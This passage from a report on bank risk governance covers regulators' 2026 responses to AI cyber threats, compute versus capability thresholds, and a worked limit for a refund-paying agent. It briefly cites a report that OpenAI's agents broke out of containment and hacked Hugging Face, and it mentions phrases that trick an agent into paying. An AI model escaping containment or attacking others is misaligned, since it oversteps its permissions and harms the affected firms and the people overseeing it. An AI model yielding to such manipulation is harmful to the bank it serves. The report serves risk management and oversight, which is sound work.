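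The same evidence could therefore justify a review without justifying a restriction. The calculation also understates the drawbacks of frequent alarms, because it counts the hours a review takes but not the risk that, after nineteen pointless reviews, the board will take the twentieth less seriously.

### Alarm fatigue, overload, gaming and surprises

When the EBA consulted on its guidelines, the European Banking Federation (EBF) raised the problem of fatigue, arguing that not every breach deserves the same speed of escalation and notification. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, faced similar proposals. Their association, EACH, feared that involving several authorities would lead to action too early.

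They have a point about speed. A bank can allow one day to respond to a failed safeguard and three weeks to respond to a new test result. It can require two independent signs before a costly response, as the Army researchers did when they looked for several UN interventions instead of one, though waiting for the second sign leaves less time to act. A bank can also drop triggers that don't work. The EBA removed the cost of wholesale funding from its minimum list because the measure often didn't apply to the banks using it. Dropping a trigger that has never fired needs more care, because the event it is meant to detect may be rare.

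The EBA more often found the opposite fault. Banks' indicators had frequently been triggered too late, and many banks had set them too close to the regulatory minimum to give much warning.

Too many reviews could also overwhelm directors, so most triggers shouldn't reach the board. The head of security can recalculate a patching deadline, and the board needs to hear only if the bank can no longer stay within the 5% chance of intrusion that the board accepted. The FSB advises banks to weigh how comprehensive their limits are against the cost and effectiveness of monitoring them, and the same applies to triggers. The Army researchers chose only four of their 23 assumptions for detailed work, but they warned planners against shortening such a list without the leadership's agreement, because the assumption that seems too unlikely to keep may be the one that fails.

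Gaming is a more serious objection. When a high number means unwelcome work, people have a reason to keep it down, and Lehman and Silicon Valley Bank both changed a calculation when the result was inconvenient. To guard against this, someone outside the business line can measure the number, and the board can prefer events that others publish, which managers can't edit. The bank can also refuse to change a trigger's threshold while it is breached. The EBA takes nearly that position, saying that when supervisors temporarily relax their requirements in a crisis, banks should not automatically reset the matching indicators, and that exceptions need a justification and the supervisor's agreement. These defenses make gaming slower and more visible, but they won't stop a determined management team.

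Some events won't be on the list, and having a written list may even make directors less alert to them. Listing assumptions instead of events helps, because a board that has never imagined a particular attack can still notice that fixes no longer arrive in time. In its summary of a later RAND book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), RAND attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

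A board also needs a way to act without a trigger. European bank supervisors may use their early intervention powers even when none of the listed triggers has been met, according to Mondaq's *European Banking Authority publishes final guidelines on triggers for early intervention powers*. A board could likewise let its chief risk officer, or any two directors, demand a review of any limit and receive a written answer within ten working days. The January review remains as a backstop for anything they miss.

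## How organizations responded to the AI cyber capabilities of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. The announcement gave boards in many countries the same reason to reconsider their risk limits at the same time. Supervisors first told firms to strengthen their defenses and fix flaws faster, and in July and August some also told boards to review their risk appetite. Firms reported a lot of security work, but there is very little public evidence that boards restated their limits.

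### The April announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times.

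Anthropic gave access to the model only to 11 partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. It warned that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would misuse them. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named partners, so most banks learned of the threat without being able to try the model on their own systems.

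The announcement undermined two of the assumptions behind the hypothetical bank's 14-day patching deadline. The bank's managers had expected 40 critical flaws a year, each with a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker in. A model that uncovers old flaws increases the number the bank must patch, and faster attackers increase the chance that each one is exploited. Even if attackers get no faster, more than 51 critical flaws a year would push the chance of an intrusion past the board's 5% limit. With 80 flaws the chance is 7.7%, and if each flaw is also five times as likely to be exploited, it is 33%.

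American officials reacted quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the largest banks together to discuss the model, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed's Bowman outlines 3 steps*. Written guidance lagged. On 17 April the three federal banking regulators updated their advice on managing the risks of the models banks use. Quartz (2026) reports that the advice excluded generative AI and agents and set no enforceable standards. The regulators had presumably drafted most of it before the announcement. Two weeks later Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026) that AI tools were evolving much earlier than many had expected.

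### Letters to boards in April and May

On 30 April, APRA, the Australian regulator, wrote to the firms it supervises. The letter mentions Mythos, but its findings come from a late 2025 review of large banks, insurers and pension funds, so they describe how prepared firms were before the Mythos announcement.

Boards were keen on the productivity that AI promised, but many directors did not yet know enough to challenge management about the risks. They relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries. Firms tended to treat AI as "just another technology" and paid too little attention to how a model's behavior can change once it is in use. Their auditors and risk staff checked systems at single points in time or by sampling, which APRA considered poorly suited to models that adapt and degrade. Firms' timetables for fixing software flaws did not consistently match the speed of attacks.

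These habits would all delay a restatement of risk tolerance. Directors who rely on a vendor's summary may hear about a new weakness only when the vendor chooses to mention it, and last year's test may have covered a model the firm no longer runs.

APRA told boards to oversee an AI strategy consistent with the firm's risk appetite and tolerances. It also asked for "clearly defined triggers" so that firms could act in time when something was "not operating as expected". That wording would cover a customer-service agent that starts approving bad refunds, but it doesn't clearly cover a criminal's model that works as intended. APRA separately asked for timely patching, but a bank could meet both requests without having any rule that requires it to reconsider the 14-day deadline.

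ASIC, which regulates Australian companies and markets, followed on 8 May with an open letter to the firms it licenses. ASIC (2026) told them not to wait for "perfect clarity" and to discuss the letter with their boards and risk committees. It wanted directors to rely on test results, audit findings and independent checks as well as managers' assurances. Boards could not safely treat the letter as mere advice, because ASIC also cited its court case against FIIG Securities, which had to pay A$2.5 million over cybersecurity failures.

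ASIC also asked firms to consider the combined effect of related flaws, because attackers can now more easily join several small weaknesses into a serious attack. The hypothetical bank's patching deadline covers only critical flaws, so staff could fix every one on time and still leave open a route that combines three minor flaws. To close that route, the bank would have to change which flaws the deadline covers, because a shorter deadline would still exclude the minor ones.

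On 15 May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement describing frontier models as "a step-change in capability". They judged that current models were already more capable than a skilled practitioner, as well as faster and cheaper. They wanted boards to understand the risks, and firms to account for the threat in their investment decisions and to fix more flaws more quickly. They added in a footnote that they did not intend the statement to introduce new expectations. ASIC had also described its requests as familiar ones in a changed environment.

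That position is more consistent than it sounds, because a rule requiring firms to fix flaws promptly can keep its wording while "promptly" comes to mean three days instead of 14. But a board that has written "14 days" into its own limits has to revise the number, and neither letter told boards to check theirs.

### When faster patching means more downtime

Banks soon pointed out that tightening one risk limit could make them exceed another. AFME, a trade association for large banks, warned in *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter to the European Central Bank (ECB) dated 26 May, that firms might need to adjust "risk parameters (including service downtime)" to install fixes. It asked supervisors to allow this.

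Installing fixes more often can conflict with a limit on downtime. Suppose a bank takes a service offline for an hour to install each batch of fixes. Customers lose about 26 hours of service a year if the bank does this every 14 days, and about 104 if it does so every three and a half days. A board that tolerates 50 hours a year would then have to accept more downtime, accept more risk of intrusion, or pay for a system that staff can update without switching it off.

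AFME also made more self-interested requests. It asked the ECB to delay inspections and simulated attacks and to cancel a questionnaire on technology risk, arguing that these took time from the specialists who would be fixing flaws. It wanted supervisors to tell firms privately about any extra flexibility, because a public announcement might weaken confidence in the financial system. That worry is reasonable, but telling firms privately also means that customers might never learn that their bank had decided to accept longer outages.

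### Supervisors turn to risk appetite

On 7 July, the ECB made the most explicit request for a restatement of risk tolerance. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), Claudia Buch, chair of its supervisory board, told the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks that the threat had shifted for the long term. An annex asked banks to review their risk appetite frameworks and update their metrics, tolerance thresholds and controls, including how often they install fixes. The review was to cover both the banks' own use of AI and their indirect exposure to its use by others.

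Buch also suggested that banks consider whether their wider risk appetite, including their lending policies, still reflected the risks. A bank with excellent security can lose money if a cyberattack ruins a company it has lent to.

Banks had until 31 October to submit action plans. Euronews (2026) reports that the ECB planned to discuss each plan with the bank concerned and compare plans across the sector. The ECB postponed the questionnaire from September to February 2027.

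Other European bodies were less specific about limits. On the same day, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned that frontier models would help attackers more than defenders in the short to medium term, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities described possible precautions under existing law in their *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026).

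The ECB's deadline for banks' plans fell nearly seven months after Anthropic's announcement. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. If that lag held, criminals could have had a model as capable as Mythos Preview before the plans were due. However, the ECB told banks to start work without delay, so the deadline applied only to the written plans, and a careful bank would have acted much sooner.

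In June and July, the Australian regulators APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables to ask firms what they had done. More than 600 people from over 380 organizations took part. According to their *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), participants reported that boards had become more engaged with the threat, and that Anthropic's post about Mythos had been a "crystallising moment" for many. Participants also wanted boards to settle questions of risk appetite and authority before a crisis, since there might be no time to escalate them during one.

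The publication lists what a prepared firm should be able to show, including evidence that frontier AI "has influenced governance, risk appetite or investment decisions". This is a better test than asking whether directors are aware of the threat, because it requires evidence that a decision changed. But it is easy to pass, because influence on any one of the three is enough. A bank would pass if it bought a new scanning tool and left its deadline at 14 days, or if it responded to the threat by raising its tolerance for intrusions.

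The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, came closest to describing a risk limit that had become outdated. In guidance written with the Australian Institute of Company Directors and published on 5 August, the agency warned that advances in AI "may rapidly invalidate organisations’ current risk tolerance" (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advised directors to ask managers which assumptions support the current risk assessments, and whether the organization has reviewed its risk tolerance and still considers it appropriate. The guidance is for organizations of all kinds, including small businesses.

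The questions are good, but directors who ask only whether the tolerance is "still appropriate" might raise it to match the new risk. The hypothetical bank would do better to keep its 5% tolerance and shorten the patching deadline.

### Pressure in the autumn

On 31 August Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" facing the global financial system. He urged firms to prepare for several of them to be disrupted at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). This affects how firms calculate risk limits as well as how they plan for recovery, because a bank that relies on a competitor or a shared supplier as its fallback has assumed that the fallback will still work when its own systems fail.

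American bank supervisors asked more questions but set few new requirements. The Standard's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that by June AI had become part of every bank examination, though regulators were not yet prescriptive. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that on 29 September the Federal Reserve's vice chair called on boards and managers to be active in preventing cyber incidents, but wanted oversight to vary with a bank's size and complexity.

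In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese technology, used AI agents for defense, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months. Also in October, the security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code in an attack on South Korean banks.

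By December, the companies that supply banks' software were also under pressure. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) describes calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. A bank can't install a fix until its supplier releases it, and the hypothetical bank's 14-day limit starts only then. If the supplier releases the fix 60 days after attackers learn of the flaw, the bank can be exposed for 74 days and still report full compliance.

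### What firms did

Firms did more security work. Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings* reports that in May, banks in the United States, Europe and Japan reviewed old systems and sped up repairs, while smaller institutions relied on information from larger ones. ASIC praised the more advanced Australian firms for sharing what they had learned.

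Organizations found flaws more easily than they fixed them. In a September review, the FCA reported that several firms saw limited benefit from automated searches when their other processes could not keep up with the results. Regulation Tomorrow's (2026) summary of the review adds that risk committees and senior leaders may need a clearer view of how frontier AI affects their firms' lists of known flaws, repairs and dependence on suppliers. A committee that sees only the share of fixes installed on time would miss a growing backlog of unassessed flaws.

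| | What supervisors asked for | What firms and directors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Faster and more frequent fixes | Faster repairs, but more findings than some firms could handle |
| Board attention | Discussion at the board, backed by evidence | More engagement at financial firms, though cyber ranked below other concerns among Australian directors |
| Decisions in a crisis | Authority and escalation settled beforehand | Exercises that exposed unclear authority |
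| Risk appetite | A review of metrics and thresholds | A request for flexibility on downtime |

*How AI is forcing boards to rethink cyber readiness* (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2026) reports that, in a survey of Australian directors, cyber risk was among the top five concerns four years earlier but had been outside the top five for the past 18 months, behind matters such as geopolitics and productivity. This seems to conflict with what APRA and ASIC heard at their roundtables, but most of those 18 months came before Mythos Preview, the survey covered directors in general rather than those at financial firms, and a ranking can fall because other worries have grown. Mark Rigotti, the directors' institute's chief executive, said he couldn't think of a director who was ignoring cyber risk. He was more concerned that boards had prepared for the wrong kind of attack.

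The same article describes a survey of 150 senior decision-makers by the law firm MinterEllison. The survey found that 95% of their organizations had a formal framework for governing AI, and 71% had suffered at least one cyber incident in the past year. Having a framework is weak evidence that an organization's limits are current. APRA had found that few of the large firms it examined had put their AI governance into practice, and a framework can be in place for years without anyone recalculating a deadline.

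Direct evidence that organizations restated their risk appetite is much harder to find. AFME's letter shows that banks were considering changing their downtime limits, but it doesn't name any bank that had done so. APRA and ASIC did not say how many of the 380 organizations could meet their own test. If many had offered a revised risk appetite as evidence, the regulators would probably have mentioned it, since they were looking for good examples to share.

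Some boards may have restated their risk tolerance privately. Banks rarely publish their full risk appetite statements, the plans sent to the ECB are confidential, and most European and American banks will not issue annual reports for 2026 until early 2027. The ECB's comparison of the October plans could eventually provide better evidence, if it covers which limits banks changed as well as which tools they bought.

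A change in insurance could also force a board to reconsider its limits. The British authorities told firms to consider whether they had appropriate cover but did not connect this to risk appetite. Suppose a serious intrusion would cost the hypothetical bank $10 million and its policy would pay $8 million. If the insurer renews the policy but excludes attacks carried out with AI, the bank's loss from such an attack rises from $2 million to $10 million, even though its defenses and the attackers have not changed. The exclusion could also lead to long disputes, because it may be impossible to prove whether an intruder used AI. A board that counted on the insurance when it set its tolerance should treat a new exclusion, or a sharp rise in price, as a failed assumption.

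### The order restricting access

In June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions on access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which also called into question the assumption that a bank would keep its access to the AI tools it used. iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* notes that the Australian guidance for directors, which came out after the order but did not mention it, told boards to treat foreign control of their AI suppliers as a cyber risk. The European Systemic Risk Board similarly warned that relying on AI companies outside the EU created "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks".

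Boards usually plan for a supplier that goes bankrupt, has an outage or raises its prices. In this case, a government could cut off a supplier that was working well and wanted to keep its customers. A second supplier in the same country might offer little protection, since one government order could cover both.

An organization that loses a defensive tool may also be unable to meet a limit it has just tightened. Suppose the hypothetical bank cuts its patching deadline to three and a half days by using a frontier model to test fixes, then loses access to the model and needs ten days again. If attackers are still five times as likely to exploit each flaw as the bank originally assumed, the yearly chance of an intrusion rises from about 5% to 13%. Before its board approves the shorter deadline, the bank should know how fast it can patch without the model.

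By 6 October, Anthropic was inviting security teams to apply to use a newer model, Mythos 5.1, under a program with three levels of access. A bank that had assumed the June restriction was permanent would have needed to review its plans again four months later.

### The switch to new encryption

The ECB's July letter also raised the risk from quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption that banks use if they become powerful enough. The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, rely on different mathematical problems. Buch told banks that the switch might take longer than their other security work but "must start now".

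Cryptographers often plan a change of encryption with a rule credited to Michele Mosca. In this rule, X is the number of years that data must stay secret, Y is the number of years needed to replace the current encryption, and Z is the number of years until somebody can break it. If X + Y is greater than Z, the organization is already late, because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it later. A bank that must protect records for seven years and needs three to switch has two years to spare if Z is 12, but is two years late if Z falls to eight.

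Most discussion of Z has been about when quantum computers will be powerful enough to break encryption. But Z would also fall if an AI system found a mathematical weakness in the encryption, and a bank whose only trigger was progress in quantum hardware would have no warning. A trigger tied to the assumption that nobody can break the bank's encryption would cover both cases.

Directors can't calculate Z precisely, but a bank can work on reducing Y without knowing Z. The bank needs to list where it uses the older algorithms before it can set a credible completion date or work out how much sooner it could finish if Z fell.

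## Writing a limit around what a system can do, not what it is called

A technology-indexed limit applies to a named product, technique or class of technology, so it misses the same danger from anything with a different name. For example, a trigger that names only quantum hardware misses other threats to encryption, and limits on AI can have the same flaw. A capability-indexed limit applies to any system that can do a stated thing at a stated level. It should last longer, but it is harder to check, and it also needs to cover what the system is permitted to do.

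### Five things a limit can name

A limit can be based on a technology, a capability, an input (such as the computing used to train a model), a permission (what a system may access or decide), or an outcome (such as a financial loss). Regulators and AI developers have used all five.

American banking regulators set the scope of their April advice by type of technology, leaving out generative AI and agents. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses both the amount of computation that goes into training and the harm that results. According to the National Law Review, it covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of a catastrophe includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

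The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example that some developers treat a system's ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as intolerable without sufficient safeguards. A limit can also cover what a system is permitted to do. *APRA's AI letter* (Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) lists human involvement in high-risk decisions among the Australian regulator's minimum expectations.

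| The limit names | Example | How an auditor checks it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology | Generative AI | Searches the software inventory for the label | A supplier adds the same ability to a product with another name |
| An input | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Asks the developer for its training records | Better methods get the same ability from less computing |
| A capability | Helping novices make weapons of mass destruction | Tests what people can do with and without the system | The test becomes too easy, or the ability becomes common |
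| A permission | A person takes part in high-risk decisions | Reads the access settings and logs | The system, or anyone trying to trick it, becomes more skilled |
| An outcome | More than $1 billion in damage from one incident | Adds up the harm afterwards | People change what they will accept |

Limits on permissions are the easiest to write for an organization that uses AI, because it sets the permissions itself. Limits on outcomes stay relevant longest, since a death is equally bad whatever machine caused it, but nobody should wait for 50 deaths to learn that a limit was too loose.

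A law can combine two of the five and still miss an event that worries people. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

### How training compute stopped tracking ability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. A 2023 US executive order set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and required developers of models above it to notify the government and share safety test results. President Trump revoked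 the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold later that year.

Lawmakers like compute as a measure because developers know how much they use and can predict it before training starts. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, called compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommended using it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

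In 2025 the main worry was that the American threshold would cover too many models. In its guide to SB 53, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expected more developers to cross the threshold as computing improved and investment grew. Another law firm, Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), cited an Epoch AI forecast of about ten models at or above 10²⁶ by 2026.

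On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the opposite worry for lawmakers. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, the figure includes training after a model's first stage. SB 53's count also includes later training, so the two are comparable. One commenter in the discussion pointed out that because Kaplan wrote "most", Anthropic's strongest models could have used more.

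SB 53 still covers a developer that has trained even one model above the 10²⁶ threshold, so Kaplan's statement does not exempt Anthropic from the law. But it means a company could build a model close to the frontier without ever reaching that threshold.

A legal limit set in computing operations loosens over time, even if nobody amends it, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. If methods improve by a factor of A, a limit of L operations allows models that would once have needed A × L. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every six months. After two years, A is 16, and a developer can get from 10²⁶ operations what used to take 1.6 × 10²⁷, so the limit is 16 times looser.

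Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but at that rate a cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset only about 20 months of progress. It would also catch more companies whose models are far from the frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this complaint about a bill that Anthropic had drafted with a 10²⁵ threshold. Sacks and Kaplan are each right about part of the problem, because the same threshold can be too low for ordinary developers and too high for an efficient one.

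Compute is also harder to audit than it looks. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November Sacks put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations. Four days later, Kaplan gave a figure less than a tenth as large for most of Anthropic's models. The developer knows the true number, but its customers and critics have to estimate it or trust the developer's figure.

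Other measurements from training have a similar problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before its later training. Kaplan's reply included evidence that models with nearly the same loss can differ in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives scores from Anthropic's internal capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The testers used different settings for different models, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

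A limit on one input gives people a reason to substitute another. For example, Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition, and the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. These reviews could correct the compute threshold, but compute would still not be a good measure of what a model can do.

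### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wanted regulators and developers to start from the harm. In their terms, a risk threshold is the amount of risk that is acceptable. For example, an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability that requires the developer to add safeguards once a system has it. A board's tolerance is therefore a kind of risk threshold, and a capability threshold is closer to a limit.

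Older industries use risk thresholds routinely. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

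A board can use risk thresholds to express different dangers in the same units, which helps directors avoid spending heavily on one risk while neglecting a larger one. Because directors choose the threshold in advance, managers can't wait to see an estimate and then call it acceptable. Managers can still lower the estimate, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. AI risk estimates are especially easy to argue over because engineers have no long record of AI failures like the one they have for aircraft parts.

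Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. The developer or regulator first chooses an acceptable level of risk, then maps how harm could happen, and finally works out which capabilities would push the risk above that level.

The hypothetical bank can do the same with its patching deadline. With 40 critical flaws a year, the board's 5% tolerance for a serious intrusion allows a chance of about 0.13% per flaw. The security team then works out what new ability would let attackers push the chance above that. It might be the ability to build a working attack within a week of a fix's release, using a tool that ordinary criminals can get. The bank makes that ability its capability threshold and shortens the deadline if attackers reach it.

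Koessler and colleagues found that AI developers mostly asked whether an ability could cause great harm and paid little attention to how likely the harm was. That can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defenses. This is why the bank's threshold mentions what ordinary criminals can get.

### What lawyers learned from technology-neutral rules

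Legal scholars have debated whether rules should name technologies since long before the current AI boom. Reed (2007) pointed out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that people who call for "technology neutrality" mean several different things by it. For a risk limit, the useful meaning is that the rule applies the same way whatever tool someone uses.

*Recurring Dilemmas*, a 2007 article by the Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses, describes the problems that new technology can create for the law. A new technology may need a new rule, or it may be unclear how an old rule applies to it. The old rule may also cover too much or too little, or no longer serve a purpose. A compute threshold can cover systems that pose little risk and also miss some that are dangerous.

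Koops (2006) argued in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* that lawmakers should avoid naming particular technologies so that a law lasts, but only as far as people can still tell what the law requires. He suggested mixing abstract and concrete rules, placing them at different levels of law, and evaluating them periodically.

*Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) explains why people may prefer concrete rules. A company can easily follow a rule that requires a certain component, but if the rule states only the result, a small company may have to guess which technology would achieve it. Some regulations therefore add examples of technologies that would comply, and a bank could do the same for its limits.

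If a limit's wording no longer fits, its purpose can help staff interpret it. Leenes, a professor at Tilburg University, describes how the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether a property provision covered electricity. The court reasoned that the provision existed to protect the owner's assets, and it treated electricity as an asset worth protecting because people can control, transfer and accumulate it, and it has value. Bank staff applying an old limit to a new system could reason in the same way, provided that the limit states its purpose.

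Neutral wording is also risky because its writers decide how to treat machines they have never seen. American copyright law was meant to treat old and new technologies equally, so that Congress would not have to keep revising it. Greenberg (2016) challenged that approach in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*. *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, a reply, accepts much of his analysis but attributes some of the problems to judges who did not follow the principle faithfully.

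Australia's experience with AI supports Koops's mixture of general and specific rules. APRA kept its general rules for financial firms, describing them as "technology and vendor agnostic". As Nixon and colleagues explain, it also added expectations specific to AI, such as controls on agents and tests of AI-written code. The general rules were still useful, but firms needed to know how they applied to the systems they were using.

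### Three premises, and what is wrong with them

The argument for writing a limit around what a system can do, instead of its name, has three premises, none of them quite right as stated: harm depends on what systems can do, names change faster than abilities, and people can state and test abilities.

Two systems with the same abilities and access can do the same damage, whatever their suppliers call them. A model that could empty every account at the bank is harmless on a computer with no route to the payment system, while a much weaker model with no cap on refunds could lose the bank a lot of money. A limit on the bank's own AI that mentions only capability would therefore restrict the wrong system. This objection to limits based only on capability is weaker for AI that attackers use, because the bank doesn't control its permissions. The bank instead has to ask who can obtain the ability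 and whether its defenses would stop them.

The claim about names is false in some cases. People have used "generative AI" for years while the systems it describes have changed enormously, and Claude Mythos Preview improved under the same name. The bank needs only the weaker premise that names and abilities change independently, so people can't tell from a name when the risk has changed.

Capability clauses also need review because they can become outdated. In April 2026, a clause covering any model that could complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack would have applied only to Mythos Preview. As ordinary models catch up, the same clause will cover too many of them to help a bank decide which ones need special treatment.

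The last premise is the most doubtful, because testing an ability can be a large project. To test whether a model helps with a biological attack, the Frontier Model Forum describes asking novices to simulate a sequence of steps, with and without the model, and measuring how much more often they succeed with it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role that governments and developers expect of them. It is unclear whether anyone can measure general capability well enough, but a bank with a narrow limit may need only a narrow test, such as its daily batch of refund requests with known answers. If the bank has no good test, it can refuse permission until it has one.

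### Rewriting the bank's agent limit

The hypothetical bank's current limit lets "the agent" refund up to $50 without supervision. The limit applies only to that product, so it doesn't cover any other system that pays refunds. The cap also stays the same however many mistakes the agent makes.

If a share e of the bank's 100,000 yearly refunds is wrong and each wrong refund costs at most c dollars, the loss is at most 100,000 × e × c. To stay within the board's $250,000 tolerance, e × c must not exceed $2.50. If 1 refund in 50 is wrong, the cap c could be as high as $125, but if 1 in 10 is wrong, it would have to be no more than $25. To use only half the tolerance, managers would keep e × c at or below $1.25.

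A new clause could read:

1. The purpose of this limit is to keep wrongful refunds within $250,000 a year.
2. It applies to any system, from any supplier, that can turn a customer's own words into a payment.
3. A system may pay up to $50 on a claim without approval if it decides no more than 1 in 40 of the bank's test requests wrongly, and up to $200 if it decides no more than 1 in 500 wrongly. Staff outside the customer-service department run the test every day.
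4. The cap covers everything the system pays on one claim. If the system's payments reach $25,000 in a day, they stop until a person restarts them.
5. Until a system passes the test, a person must approve every payment. The same applies after any known change to its model, tools or access, until it passes again.

The second item describes a capability that matters because anyone who can persuade the system can get money from it. The third ties the permission to how well the system performs. At the highest error rates allowed, e × c is $1.25 for the $50 cap and $0.40 for the $200 cap. In case the test misses something, the fourth stops a customer from splitting a large claim into several small refunds and limits the loss on any one day to a tenth of the year's tolerance. The last item is the default, which makes whoever wants to use a new system responsible for getting it tested.

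Suppose the supplier of the bank's complaints software adds a feature called Smart Resolution, which reads complaints and pays refunds. The old limit covers only the customer-service agent, so it does not apply. In a year, Smart Resolution makes 20,000 payments averaging $80 and gets 1 in 10 wrong, which costs $160,000. The agent could make up to $100,000 in mistakes without exceeding its own limit, so the total could reach $260,000, above the board's tolerance. Under the new clause, Smart Resolution would need approval for every payment until it passed the test, which it would almost certainly fail with 1 payment in 10 wrong.

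The new clause works less well for the bank's old telephone menu. When a caller says "duplicate", a simple program looks for two identical charges and refunds one of them. It has worked for ten years without a mistake, and the old limit rightly didn't cover it. The new clause does, because the program turns a customer's words into a payment. The bank's written test requests don't work on a telephone menu, so a person has to check each refund until someone designs a suitable test. If the menu pays 30,000 refunds a year and each check costs $2 of a person's time, the bank will spend $5,000 a month without preventing any mistakes.

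The bank could fix this with a short list of named exceptions, which managers maintain under the board's general clause, much as Koops suggested for law. The list could exempt the telephone menu. Managers could also use it to ban a particular model within an hour of someone publishing a phrase that tricks the model into paying, since the bank's own test might not include that phrase. Each entry should have an expiry date, because the names can become outdated as easily as the old limit did.

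## Which measures of capability a limit could rely on

A limit based on a capability works only while someone can measure that capability. The hypothetical bank needs to know how often its own refund agent makes mistakes and when attackers' models become good enough to make a 14-day patching deadline unsafe. It could use the length of task a model can finish, an index built from many benchmarks, a model's loss in early training, tests of one dangerous ability, or trials on the bank's own work. These measures suit different limits, and any of them can stop working.

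### The length of tasks a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by their 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). This is the time human experts typically need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish a task several times faster than a person.

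METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. Each model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

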